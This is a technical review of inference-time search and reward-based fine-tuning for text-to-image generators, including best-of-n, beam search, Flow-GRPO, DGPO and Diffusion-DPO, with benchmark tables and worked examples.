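Xu and colleagues ran an early comparison of best-of-n selection and fine-tuning. They used each of three reward models either to pick the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or to fine-tune the generator, from which they then took a single image. They fine-tuned with their own method, ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient to update the generator. Annotators then ranked the images made for each prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred the result to an ordinary image from the unchanged generator, for prompts from real users and for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

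| Reward | Best of 64, user prompts | Fine-tuned, user prompts | Best of 64, difficult prompts | Fine-tuned, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.2% | 52.9% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 72.2% | 56.9% | 72.7% | 55.1% |
| ImageReward | 73.3% | 58.4% | 74.4% | 58.7% |

Selection won by a wide margin with every reward, but it used 64 times as much generation compute per request. The result is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns one old generator and one early training method.

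On user prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.11 for ordinary images, 0.70 for images selected with PickScore and 1.34 for images selected with ImageReward itself. Selecting with ImageReward instead of PickScore nearly doubled the score, but people's preference for the selected images rose by only about one percentage point. Most of the extra score apparently didn't reflect anything the annotators preferred, as one would expect when the same model both selects and grades the images. Training shows a similar effect. The generator fine-tuned with ImageReward averaged 0.61 on it, about the same as the 0.63 for images selected with HPS, but people preferred the HPS selections to the baseline 67.2% of the time and the fine-tuned generator's images only 58.4%.

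Reward models are more reliable at shortlisting images than at picking the best one. Out of eight images per prompt, ImageReward ranked people's favorite first on 39.6% of prompts and in its top four on 90.8%. An application can therefore use a reward model to choose four candidates to show the user.

### Searching around a promising noise

Best-of-n draws each noise at random, without using the scores of earlier images. In January 2025, Ma and colleagues set out a framework for inference-time scaling in which a developer chooses the reward and the search algorithm separately. Its simplest algorithm is best-of-n, which they call random search, and they compared it with two algorithms that use the scores to guide the search.

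Zero-order search starts from a random noise sample and makes several slightly altered copies. It generates an image from each, picks the copy whose image scores best and repeats from there. It is called zero-order because it needs only scores, not gradients.

Search over paths selects among images during denoising. It partly denoises a few candidates, makes several copies of each, and adds different fresh noise to each copy. It then removes slightly more noise than it added and keeps the best copies. Reward models are designed for finished images, so the search scores the network's current estimate of the clean image. It repeats this cycle until the images are finished.

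The main test used FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with a budget of 2,880 network runs per prompt, enough for 96 images at 30 steps each. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which played no part in the search, graded every result from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt, visual quality and originality. Single images generated without search averaged 84.29.

| Reward guiding the search | Best-of-n | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
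|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic reward | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| All three, by average rank | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Plain best-of-n beat the other two methods in every row. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the other methods searching close to their starting points, so they use their budget to improve candidates that may have been mediocre to begin with. The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The combined reward ranks the candidates by each of the three scores and averages the ranks, which makes it harder for an image to win because of one model's quirks.

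Most of the improvement was in originality and accuracy to the prompt. In a run with the combined reward and 64 rounds of search, originality rose from 67.58 to 75.38 and accuracy to the prompt from 89.35 to 93.83. Visual quality rose only from 93.00 to 93.57, and internal consistency did not change. A language model assigned these grades, and it is unclear how many people would notice a difference of four points.

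Selecting for a narrow reward made images slightly worse on other measures. Selecting for the aesthetic score raised it from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69, and selecting for CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. On T2I-CompBench, which checks colours, shapes, counts and positions with separate models, selecting for the aesthetic score reduced the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58. Selecting with ImageReward raised it to 0.74 and improved every other category as well. Ma and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for search that exploits a reward's bias. The losses stayed small because every image still comes from the unchanged generator.

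They also report that a much smaller generator, PixArt-Σ, beats FLUX.1-dev when it searches with a tenth of the computing that FLUX uses for one image. The grades are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because PixArt-Σ was already slightly ahead without search, with a grade of 84.67. Search did close a gap on ImageReward, but that model was part of the combined reward used for selection.

### Climbing the reward's gradient

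If the reward model and the generator are both differentiable, a program can calculate how to change the starting noise so that the score goes up. ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization), which Eyring and colleagues published in 2024, does this for generators that make an image in a single step. It looks for the noise ε that maximises

λ₁ × r₁(prompt, G(ε)) + λ₂ × r₂(prompt, G(ε)) + … + λ₀ × K(ε)

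K(ε) = (d − 1) × ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

G(ε) is the image the generator makes from the noise for this prompt, each r is a reward model, and the λs are weights. K keeps the noise realistic. It is the log-probability, up to a constant, of the length ‖ε‖ of a random noise with d numbers, and it peaks where the length is √(d − 1). For a Stable Diffusion image of 512 × 512 pixels, d is 16,384 and the peak is at a length of 128. Almost every random noise has a length close to that, and a generator can produce nonsense from noise of a different length. The program generates an image, computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the noise, moves the noise a small step along the gradient and repeats.

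Gradient search keeps the generator's weights fixed, but the limit for best-of-n no longer applies. It can reach noises that random sampling would almost never draw, which helps when those noises produce dumplings. It also finds the reward model's blind spots more efficiently, because K restricts only the length of the noise, not its direction.

One-step generators suit the method because the gradient has to pass back through every run of the network. With 30 or 50 runs, this takes a lot of memory, or extra time if the program saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. Ma and colleagues tried gradient search with a multi-step generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object class. Each round needed about three times as much computing as a round of zero-order search, which uses no gradients. With equal total computing, gradient search improved faster at first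 but had no significant advantage in the end. They measured this with standard statistics for ImageNet pictures, so the result is weak evidence about text prompts or learned preference rewards.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n uses much of its computation to finish images that it then discards. A program can instead start many candidates, score them partway and continue with the better ones. Yu and colleagues use 35 denoising steps and drop the lower-scoring half of the candidates after every seventh step. Sixteen candidates that shrink to eight, four, two and one need 217 steps in total, about the same as the 210 needed for six complete images. If the program never dropped the candidate that would have scored highest, it would get the best of 16 images with about the computation needed for the best of six. Under the normal assumption, this would raise the gain in reward from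 about 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations.

Discarding low-scoring candidates partway through generation sometimes removes the one that would have scored best, because reward models are trained on finished pictures. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary reward models give higher scores to simple, cartoonish candidates early in a run, since these already have sharp edges while a detailed scene is still blurred. They compared early and final rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found a value of 0.26 after 7 of the 35 steps. They then trained a version of each reward model to predict the final score from the unfinished picture, using the generator's own runs as examples. This raised the coefficient to 0.41 after 7 steps, and from 0.52 to 0.65 after 14.

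The pruning method was tested on FLUX.1-dev against other searches, each using about as much computing as generating six complete images. When ImageReward guided the search, the average ImageReward score was 0.99 for a single image and 1.39 for best-of-6. Zero-order search reached 1.31 and search over paths reached 1.32. Sequential Monte Carlo methods, which copy promising half-finished images and discard weak ones, reached between 1.33 and 1.37. The full pruning method, with the retrained rewards and the added variety, reached 1.68.

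Two independent groups have found that best-of-n selection is hard to beat with local search on FLUX.1-dev. Part of the reason is that this generator follows a fixed path from each initial noise sample, so a search must add randomness to branch partway, and the sampler then needs more steps. Even with three times as many steps, the random sampler scored lower than the ordinary deterministic one.

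The advantage of pruning is less certain. Pruning alone, with unmodified rewards, scored 1.58 on ImageReward on a validation set, compared with 1.53 for the best competing method, so most of the gain came from retraining the rewards. Yu and colleagues also measured all of these results with the same reward models that guided the search. The 2023 comparison showed that people can see little improvement even when the guiding score rises a lot.

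### Beam search in autoregressive generators

Autoregressive generators build an image in a fixed order, so several candidates can share the same beginning. Riise and colleagues use this to run beam search on Infinity-2B, a 2-billion-parameter generator that makes an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. Beam search, which comes from language models, keeps a few partial images and extends each in several ways. In their medium setting, it keeps three partial images and generates five continuations of each at every stage. It completes all 15 images so that the reward model can score finished pictures, then carries the partial versions of the best three into the next stage.

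This makes 195 images over 13 stages. The early ones need all 13 runs of the network, but later ones reuse a stored beginning, so they need fewer, down to one at the last stage. The total is 1,365 runs, compared with 2,535 for generating 195 images separately.

When ImageReward guided the search, the average ImageReward score on DrawBench was 0.94 for a single image, 1.48 for the best of 195 separate images and 1.59 for beam search. The two methods scored almost the same on measures that didn't guide the search. The aesthetic score was 6.05 for best-of-n and 6.10 for beam search, and CLIPScore was 0.73 for both. Beam search scored slightly higher on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, with, for example, 0.30 against 0.27 for spatial relations and 0.62 against 0.61 for counting. Beam search therefore seems to reach about the same quality as best-of-n with little more than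 half the computation.

The choice of reward again mattered more for some kinds of prompt than for others. With LLaVA-OneVision as the judge, the score rose to 0.36 for spatial relations and 0.67 for counting. At half a second per image, though, judging 195 images takes about 98 seconds, longer than beam search takes to generate them. With ImageReward as the guide, more varied sampling improved counting slightly but made spatial relations slightly worse, probably because ImageReward is poor at recognising wrong layouts.

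On GenEval, where an object detector checks the result, beam search raised the share of correct images from 67% to 83%. Accuracy rose from 60% to 85% on counting and from 25% to 51% on object positions.

Riise and colleagues conclude that autoregressive generators are better suited to search than diffusion models, because Infinity-2B with beam search outscored the searches by Ma and colleagues on FLUX.1-dev, which has six times as many parameters. The comparison is loose because, on T2I-CompBench++, Infinity-2B could choose from 195 images and FLUX from 64, and the Infinity figures for spatial relations and counting relied on the slower LLaVA-OneVision. A single run of each network also takes a different amount of computation. Infinity does still save computation by letting candidate images share their beginnings, which FLUX's fixed paths don't allow.

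### Scoring an image before it exists

After the decoder turns the generator's compressed code into pixels, a reward model built on a multimodal language model encodes those pixels again for the language model. This decoding and re-encoding takes little compute compared with 40 denoising steps, but it makes up a large share of the total for a one-step generator.

In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) score candidate images before decoding them. They stop SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator with 20 layers, at an early layer. A small connecting network passes that layer's internal values to a language model with half a billion parameters, which estimates the probability that the image will match the prompt. Only the highest-scoring candidate goes through the remaining layers and the decoder.

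Generating and scoring one candidate this way took 102 milliseconds, 63% less than the 277 milliseconds needed with a verifier that scores the decoded picture. Because the program still has to finish the winning candidate, the time for a complete request fell by less, about 34% for best-of-2 and 54% for best-of-6. Peak memory for a single candidate fell from 13.8 to 11.8 gigabytes.

The time saved can be used to generate more candidates. The table shows GenEval accuracy when both verifiers have the same amount of time. The generator scored 71.6% without selection.

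| Time per prompt | Verifier that sees the picture | Verifier that reads the generator's internal values |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 78.1% (best of 4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 80.5% (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 80.9% (best of 15) |

The advantage almost disappears at the longest budget, where going from 9 candidates to 15 added only 0.4 points. GenEval is also not an independent measure here, because Bucciarelli and colleagues trained their verifiers on labels from its automatic scorer. Both columns benefit from this, so the comparison between them is fair, but the rise from 71.6% probably overstates the improvement people would see.

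The results depend on which layer the verifier uses. The version in the table uses layer 7. With 1,100 milliseconds per prompt, layer 1 gave 71.3%, no better than a single unselected image, and layer 19 gave 76.5%. The values in early layers are still mostly noise, while those in late layers seem to describe colours and textures more than objects. A verifier of this kind works only with the generator it was trained on, so a developer must train another for each new generator. With a second generator, PixArt-α-DMD, the gains at equal time were half a point or less, and there were small losses at two of the five budgets.

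### Repairing an image instead of choosing one

All of these searches rank images by a single number, which doesn't show what is wrong with an image. This matters most for prompts with many requirements, where every candidate may fail somewhere. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) tested such prompts using GenEval2, whose 800 prompts combine objects, counts, attributes and relations. The generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, met 79.1% of the individual requirements, but its score for meeting all of a prompt's requirements was 34.2%. Best-of-32 selection, with a multimodal language model as the judge, raised that score to 41.6%.

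EPIC instead turns the prompt into a fixed checklist and uses separate tools, such as an object detector, to check every item. If the picture has one cup too few, EPIC uses an image editor to add one. If the layout is wrong, or repeated edits fail, it generates a new image from a reworded prompt. EPIC reached 71.5% with an average of 13.6 generator or editor runs per prompt, less than half as many as best-of-32. The benchmark favours EPIC because it tests the same kinds of requirement that EPIC checks, but the gap is very large.

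Editing also avoids the main limit of selection, since an editor can replace buns with dumplings even if the generator never draws dumplings for that prompt. However, the program has to detect that something is missing. EPIC takes its checklist from the words of the prompt, so it would check for the dumplings at the New Year meal but not for the chopsticks.

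## Fine-tuning the generator with a reward

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, with the aim that a single image will score as well as a selected one did before.

### The objective and its ideal solution

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual objective:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(fine-tuned generator ‖ reference model)

The average is over the training prompts and the images the fine-tuned generator makes for them. The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Without the KL term, the optimal generator would produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt.

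The objective has an exact solution:

ideal probability of an image = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(fine-tuned generator ‖ ideal generator). The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the second is zero only when the fine-tuned generator matches the ideal one.

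For the Chinese New Year prompt, suppose 20% of the reference model's images show dumplings and score 1, while the rest show buns and score 0. The ideal share of dumplings is 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so values of β from papers that use different rewards aren't comparable.

The formula only multiplies the reference probabilities, so an image that the reference model can never make stays impossible. For rare images, the multiplier can be far larger than n, the limit for best-of-n selection. If dumplings appear in one of every 10,000 images, best-of-64 selection raises their share to 0.64% at most, while the ideal generator at β = 0.1 raises it to 69%. But a training method that learns from samples must first generate an image with dumplings, which takes about 400 batches of 24 images on average.

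Errors in the reward grow in the same way. At β = 0.1, an image that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes about 150 times as likely as an equally good image that it scores correctly.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Z is a sum over every image the generator could make, so nobody can compute the ideal probabilities directly, and training has to approach them by trial and error.

Black and colleagues tested a repeated version of the early method that gives high-scoring images more weight. They point out that weighting the logarithm of each image's probability would approximately optimize the objective, but the method weights the diffusion training loss, which is only a bound on that logarithm. Their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps, which can be computed exactly.

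They describe a run of the generator as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning for decisions that follow one another.

| Term in reinforcement learning | Meaning in a diffusion model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number and the current noisy image |
| Action | The next, slightly cleaner image |
| Policy | The generator's probability for each possible next image |
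| Reward | Zero until the last step, then the score of the finished image |

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same description in *DPOK*, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses it.

The update follows in a few lines. Call the starting noise x_T and the finished image x₀. The probability of a whole run is a product:

p(run) = p(x_T) × p(x_T₋₁ | x_T, prompt) × … × p(x₀ | x₁, prompt)

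The expected reward is the sum of p(run) × reward over all possible runs. Changing the generator's weights changes only p(run), and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of ln p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the term for the starting noise drops out because the weights don't affect it. This leaves the policy gradient:

gradient of expected reward = average over runs of [reward × sum over steps of the gradient of ln p(next image | current image, prompt)]

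At each step, the sampler computes a mean for the next image and adds random noise with a known standard deviation σ. For each number in the image's compressed code, therefore,

ln p = −(drawn value − mean)² / 2σ² + constant

Suppose the mean was 0.50 and the noise moved the value to 0.53. If the run earned a positive reward, the update moves the mean towards 0.53, which makes values near 0.53 more likely next time. A negative reward moves the mean away from 0.53. The update doesn't distinguish noise that raised the score from noise that had no effect. The changes caused by noise that had no effect cancel out over many runs, which is why the method needs so many.

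Trainers commonly subtract an average reward from each generation run's reward before computing the update. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the gradient estimate varies less from batch to batch. It also means that training makes the generator less likely to repeat runs that score below average.

The policy gradient contains the reward's value but not its gradient, so any program that returns a number can act as the reward. Besides file size, Black and colleagues used an aesthetic reward and an alignment score. To compute the alignment score, the multimodal language model LLaVA describes the generated image, and the text-comparison program BERTScore measures how much of the prompt's meaning the description covers.

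DPOK also penalises KL divergence and, like Flow-GRPO, computes it one denoising step at a time. Fan and colleagues prove that the divergence between the finished images is at most the sum of the average divergences at each step. Each step's divergence is easy to compute because it is the squared distance between the two generators' means divided by 2σ². The sum can overstate the change, because generators that produce the same images through different intermediate steps are still penalised. DPOK omits one term of the exact gradient to save computation.

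In DPOK, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with ImageReward. They report generally better alignment and image quality than from reward-weighted training, which often produced over-saturated pictures. They attribute the improvement to training on new images from the generator as it changes, instead of a fixed set from the original generator. They mostly trained a separate generator for each prompt, while Black and colleagues trained one generator on many prompts.

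### Making a flow sampler random

The policy gradient works only if each step has more than one possible outcome. A flow model's usual sampler follows a fixed path, so ln p has no usable gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore add randomness to every step in Flow-GRPO. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives the update rule, which for a step of size h amounts to

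next image = ordinary step − (σ²h / 2t) × estimated noise + σ√h × fresh noise

σ = a × √(t / (1 − t))

The estimated noise is the current noisy image plus (1 − t) times the velocity. The constant a sets the amount of randomness and is 0.7 by default (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026, *ExploreNet*).

The correction removes some of the old noise so that adding fresh noise leaves the total unchanged. At t = 0.5 in a run of 25 equal steps (h = 0.04), an ordinary step leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 in the image. The correction lowers this to 0.44. The fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 and is independent of the old noise, so the total returns to √(0.44² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.46. The generator therefore receives images at the noise level it was trained to handle. With an accurate network and small steps, the random sampler produces the same distribution of images as the original sampler.

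The match is imperfect with the few steps people use in practice. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* argues that random samplers give worse images for the same computation, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' results on FLUX.1-dev. The randomness is needed only for training, so users can return to the ordinary sampler afterwards. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion by using the deterministic sampler during training too.

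### How a group becomes an update

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO, an older general-purpose method in reinforcement learning, often relies on a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of other images for the same prompt. One round of Flow-GRPO works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and generate a group of images with the random sampler, keeping every intermediate noisy image. Li and colleagues use groups of 24.
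2. Score each finished image with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
4. Assign this advantage to every denoising step in the image's run.
5. Adjust the weights so that steps with positive advantages become more likely and steps with negative ones less likely. Then generate new groups with the changed generator.

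The policy gradient strictly applies only to images made with the current weights, so each batch would be out of date after a single update. To get several updates from a batch, the trainer multiplies each step's advantage A by a ratio ρ, which is the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The objective for one step is

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × KL(new step ‖ reference step)

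Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2, the advantage is 1.67 and the updates have already raised ρ to 1.3, the unclipped product is 2.17 and the clipped one is 2.00. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.00, so making this step still more likely doesn't increase the reward part of the objective. If the advantage is negative, lowering ρ below 0.8 doesn't increase it either. Clipping limits how far the generator moves on one batch, and the KL term keeps it close to the reference model throughout training.

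*DanceGRPO* (2025) appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO and covers both diffusion and flow models. It chooses which denoising steps to train and how to set the starting noise and the noise scale. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), it handles text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation, using generators that include Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Its headline claim is an improvement of "up to 181%" over baselines, but this is the largest figure from several benchmarks with different scales, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain.

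Autoregressive generators already make random draws, so GRPO applies to them without a new sampler. SimpleAR, for example, combines it with supervised fine-tuning.

### When almost equal scores produce full-size updates

Suppose four images in a group score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5, and the differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. Their squares average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67.

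Now suppose the scores are 0.500, 0.501, 0.501 and 0.504. The average is 0.5015 and the standard deviation is 0.0015. The differences are −0.0015, −0.0005, −0.0005 and 0.0025, and the advantages are again −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67.

| Image | Score, group 1 | Score, group 2 | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.500 | −1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.501 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.501 | −0.33 |
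| D | 1.0 | 0.504 | 1.67 |

In the first group, image D might be the only one with dumplings. In the second, all four might show buns, with slightly warmer light in image D. Both groups influence the generator's training equally. In practice, code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this reduces the second group's influence only if the constant is large compared with the spread of that group's scores.

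Normalisation lets one learning rate work for prompts whose scores vary by very different amounts, and it keeps a few prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the training. But small differences in a learned reward are often noise, judging by its accuracy on close pairs.

Li and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and trained the generator on eight of them, chosen either at random or to give the largest or smallest spread of scores. The generator learned fastest from the groups with the largest spread and slowest from those with the smallest, and the ordering was the same on eight of nine evaluation measures. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from magnified noise in the low-spread groups and how much from clearer examples in the high-spread groups, but either way a group with nearly equal scores is a poor use of computation.

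Their method, ExploreNet, is designed to produce a wider spread of scores in the first place. Flow-GRPO adds equally strong noise to every part of an image's compressed code, although some parts affect the whole scene and others only details. ExploreNet trains a second network to choose where to add stronger noise, and rewards it when the scores within a group of images differ more than usual. The developer discards this network after training, so generating an image takes no more computation than before.

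### One reward for every step

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. For example, if an early step correctly placed food on a table and a late step distorted the hands, both steps receive the same signal.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divide image generation into three stages. In the early stage, noise hides the picture and each step is only weakly linked to the final reward, so they train the generator to leave this stage quickly. They apply the preference reward only in the middle stage, with a bonus for variety, and train the generator to settle without drifting in the late stage. They report reward scores about 26.7% higher and 36.7% faster convergence.

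Another solution is to predict the final reward from a half-finished, still noisy image. In *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a network called a critic to do this. They calculate the advantage by subtracting the critic's prediction from the reward the finished image receives. If the critic predicts 0.9 and the finished image scores 0.9, the later denoising steps get no credit. A poor critic gives misleading advantages, so they train it for, say, 500 training steps before using it to update the generator. Until then, the generator learns from advantages normalised over a batch.

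Training fewer steps also saves computation. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a paper on speech generation, follows image methods such as MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast. It adds noise only within a short window of early steps, trains only those steps and uses the ordinary sampler for the rest. Yan and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice for images. Early steps have the most influence on layout, but the link between any one of them and the score is the least reliable, so the best choice may depend on whether the reward concerns layout or detail. Liu and colleagues instead save computation by using fewer denoising steps in training than in normal use.

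### How much group-based training gains

The first headline results for Flow-GRPO came from rewards that a program could check. Besides the gain on GenEval, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) cites an increase from 59% to 92% in the accuracy of text drawn inside images.

The 2026 ExploreNet experiments use a wider range of measures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval2 training prompts, with a reward from a model that answers questions about the picture. The automatic scores of the two trained generators are averages of three runs.

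| Measure | Reference model | Flow-GRPO | ExploreNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2, new prompts | 0.238 | 0.496 | 0.566 |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.696 | 0.735 |
| ImageReward | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| HPSv3 | 7.69 | 8.21 | 8.80 |
| Aesthetic reward | 5.52 | 5.50 | 5.66 |
| Human preference | 37.7% | 45.0% | 67.2% |

Flow-GRPO doubled the score it trained on but raised GenEval by only eight points. In the original Flow-GRPO experiment, which used GenEval's own checker as the reward, the same generator gained 32 points on GenEval. Much of that larger gain therefore probably came from learning GenEval's particular kind of prompt and check. Still, every measure in the table except the aesthetic reward improved under Flow-GRPO, though only GenEval2 was related to the training.

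The human preference row comes from three annotators, who each judged 216 pairs. Each score counts a tie as half a win and averages over all of a generator's comparisons. Flow-GRPO's 45.0% therefore includes its comparisons with the stronger ExploreNet, and that figure doesn't show how often people preferred Flow-GRPO to the reference model. The annotators agreed with each other 64.4% of the time.

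When Li and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with its noise raised evenly to ExploreNet's average level, the GenEval2 score fell from 0.498 to 0.437 in single runs, so more noise alone does not explain ExploreNet's result. ExploreNet with eight images per prompt did better than Flow-GRPO with 24. A well-chosen group can therefore reduce the compute spent generating images by two thirds, although running and training the second network offsets some of the saving.

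### Backpropagating through the reward

Policy gradients find a direction of improvement by trial and error. A differentiable reward supplies one directly, because the program can calculate how each pixel affects the score and then how each weight affects each pixel:

gradient of reward = (effect of pixels on reward) × (effect of weights on pixels)

Computing this gradient requires only one image, and the sampler need not be random. But the weights affect the pixels through every denoising step, so an exact calculation for a 40-step run must store or recompute the intermediate values from all 40 uses of the network. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients for DPOK because they thought differentiating through the denoising steps would waste memory and could be unstable.

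Three methods from 2023 reduce the computation or memory needed to train the generator on the reward's gradient. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops sampling at a randomly chosen late step, has the network estimate the finished picture, and scores that estimate. The gradient then passes through only one pass of the network. ReFL uses late steps because ImageReward's scores become informative only near the end of sampling, but those steps mostly determine detail rather than layout. DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate through the sampling process, and both have versions that cover only part of it to save memory.

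Backpropagation requires a reward with a usable gradient, which rules out object detectors that count items and written scores, among others. It also gives the generator precise information about the reward model's errors, because the gradient includes pixel patterns that raise the score without improving the picture.

### Training on preferred and rejected images

Diffusion-DPO removes the separate reward model. It starts from the ideal solution and solves it for the reward:

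reward = β × ln(ideal probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

A generator thus has an implied reward for every image, which depends on how much more likely it makes the image than the reference model does. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula predicts which of two images people will prefer. Both images come from the same prompt, so they share Z, which cancels.

The probability of a finished image is still out of reach, so Diffusion-DPO uses the generator's error at removing noise instead. The program adds noise to both images and measures how well the trained generator and the reference model predict it. In the form that Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, use, the loss is

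improvement = reference model's error − trained generator's error

loss = −ln σ(β × [improvement on preferred image − improvement on rejected image])

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve again, not the amount of noise. Suppose the reference model's error is 1.00 on both images, and the trained generator's error is 0.96 on the preferred image and 1.01 on the rejected one. The improvements are 0.04 and −0.01, a gap of 0.05. With β = 20, the predicted preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be the same if both errors had risen, with the rejected image's rising by 0.05 more, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the generator got better at making the preferred image.

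People can judge the pairs directly, as in Pick-a-Pic, and training doesn't require generating images, so it is stable and takes little compute. But the pairs contain only images from an earlier generator, and no new judgments are added as the trained generator moves away from it.

Lu and colleagues try to get more from each preference pair by keeping the noise that each image started from. A flow model turns starting noise into an image along a nearly straight path, but most datasets discard the noise, so Diffusion-DPO has to draw an unrelated one. Lu and colleagues generate their own pairs from 20,000 prompts and train at points on the line between each image and its starting noise. They report better preference scores on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with much less computation than Diffusion-DPO. However, HPSv2.1 chose the preferred images in these pairs, so training still depends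 on a learned reward and its errors.

### Learning from fresh images without policy gradients

Two methods from 2025 keep generating new images during training, as Flow-GRPO does, but learn only from the finished images. They don't need step probabilities or a random sampler.

Direct Group Preference Optimization (DGPO) extends the pair loss to a group. It computes the same advantages as GRPO, splits the images into those above the group's average and those at or below it, and weights each image by the absolute value of its advantage. In the example above, the image that scored 1.0 has a weight of 1.67, and the other three have weights of 1, 0.33 and 0.33, which also add up to 1.67. Z cancels for the whole group because the two sides have equal total weight. DGPO then adds noise to the images, measures the weighted improvement on each side and trains the generator to widen the gap.

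*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* reports that DGPO raised GenEval from 63% to 97% nearly 30 times faster than Flow-GRPO, and was about 20 times faster overall. DGPO is faster because it uses the ordinary sampler, which gives better images for the same computation, and doesn't train on every step of a run. It still divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.500 to 0.504 would produce the same weights as scores of 0.2 to 1.0.

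DiffusionNFT, short for Diffusion Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1 and trains on good and bad images together. *MammothModa2* (2025) gives its loss for a noised image with true velocity v:

loss = r × (v⁺ − v)² + (1 − r) × (v⁻ − v)²

v⁺ = (1 − b) × old velocity + b × new velocity

v⁻ = (1 + b) × old velocity − b × new velocity

The old velocity is the prediction of the generator that made the image, the new velocity is the prediction under training, and b is a constant. With b = 1, v⁺ is simply the new velocity and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. For a single example, the loss is lowest when

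new velocity = old velocity + (2r − 1) × (v − old velocity)

If the old prediction was −1.0 and v is −1.2, an image with r = 1 pulls the prediction to −1.2, and one with r = 0 pushes it to −0.8. An image with r = 0.5 leaves it at −1.0. Training averages these effects over many images.

| Method | Learns from | Needs the reward's gradient | Needs a random sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DPOK | Whole runs and their scores | No | Yes |
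| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Groups of runs for one prompt | No | Yes |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | The slope of the reward | Yes | No |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stored pairs of images | No | No |
| DGPO | Groups of finished images | No | No |
| DiffusionNFT | Finished images and their scores | No | No |

Judging by these results, policy gradients look like an inefficient way to train a flow model. They are still widely used, and ExploreNet is built on Flow-GRPO's objective. Li and colleagues compared ExploreNet with Flow-GRPO and two controls but not with DGPO or DiffusionNFT, so it is unclear whether better-placed noise makes training as fast as with those methods.

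### Several rewards in a released system

ByteDance's MammothModa2 (2025) generates and edits images and answers questions about them. It combines an 8-billion-parameter multimodal language model with a diffusion decoder. After ordinary training, its developers fine-tuned it with DiffusionNFT on a weighted mix of rewards because they considered any single score too narrow.

| Reward | What it contributes |
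|---|---|
| HPSv3 | General preference |
| Aesthetic predictor | Looks |
| Character recognition | Correct spelling of text in the image |
| UnifiedReward | Overall quality, from a multimodal language model |
| GenEval | Object counts, colours and positions |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Match between prompt and image |

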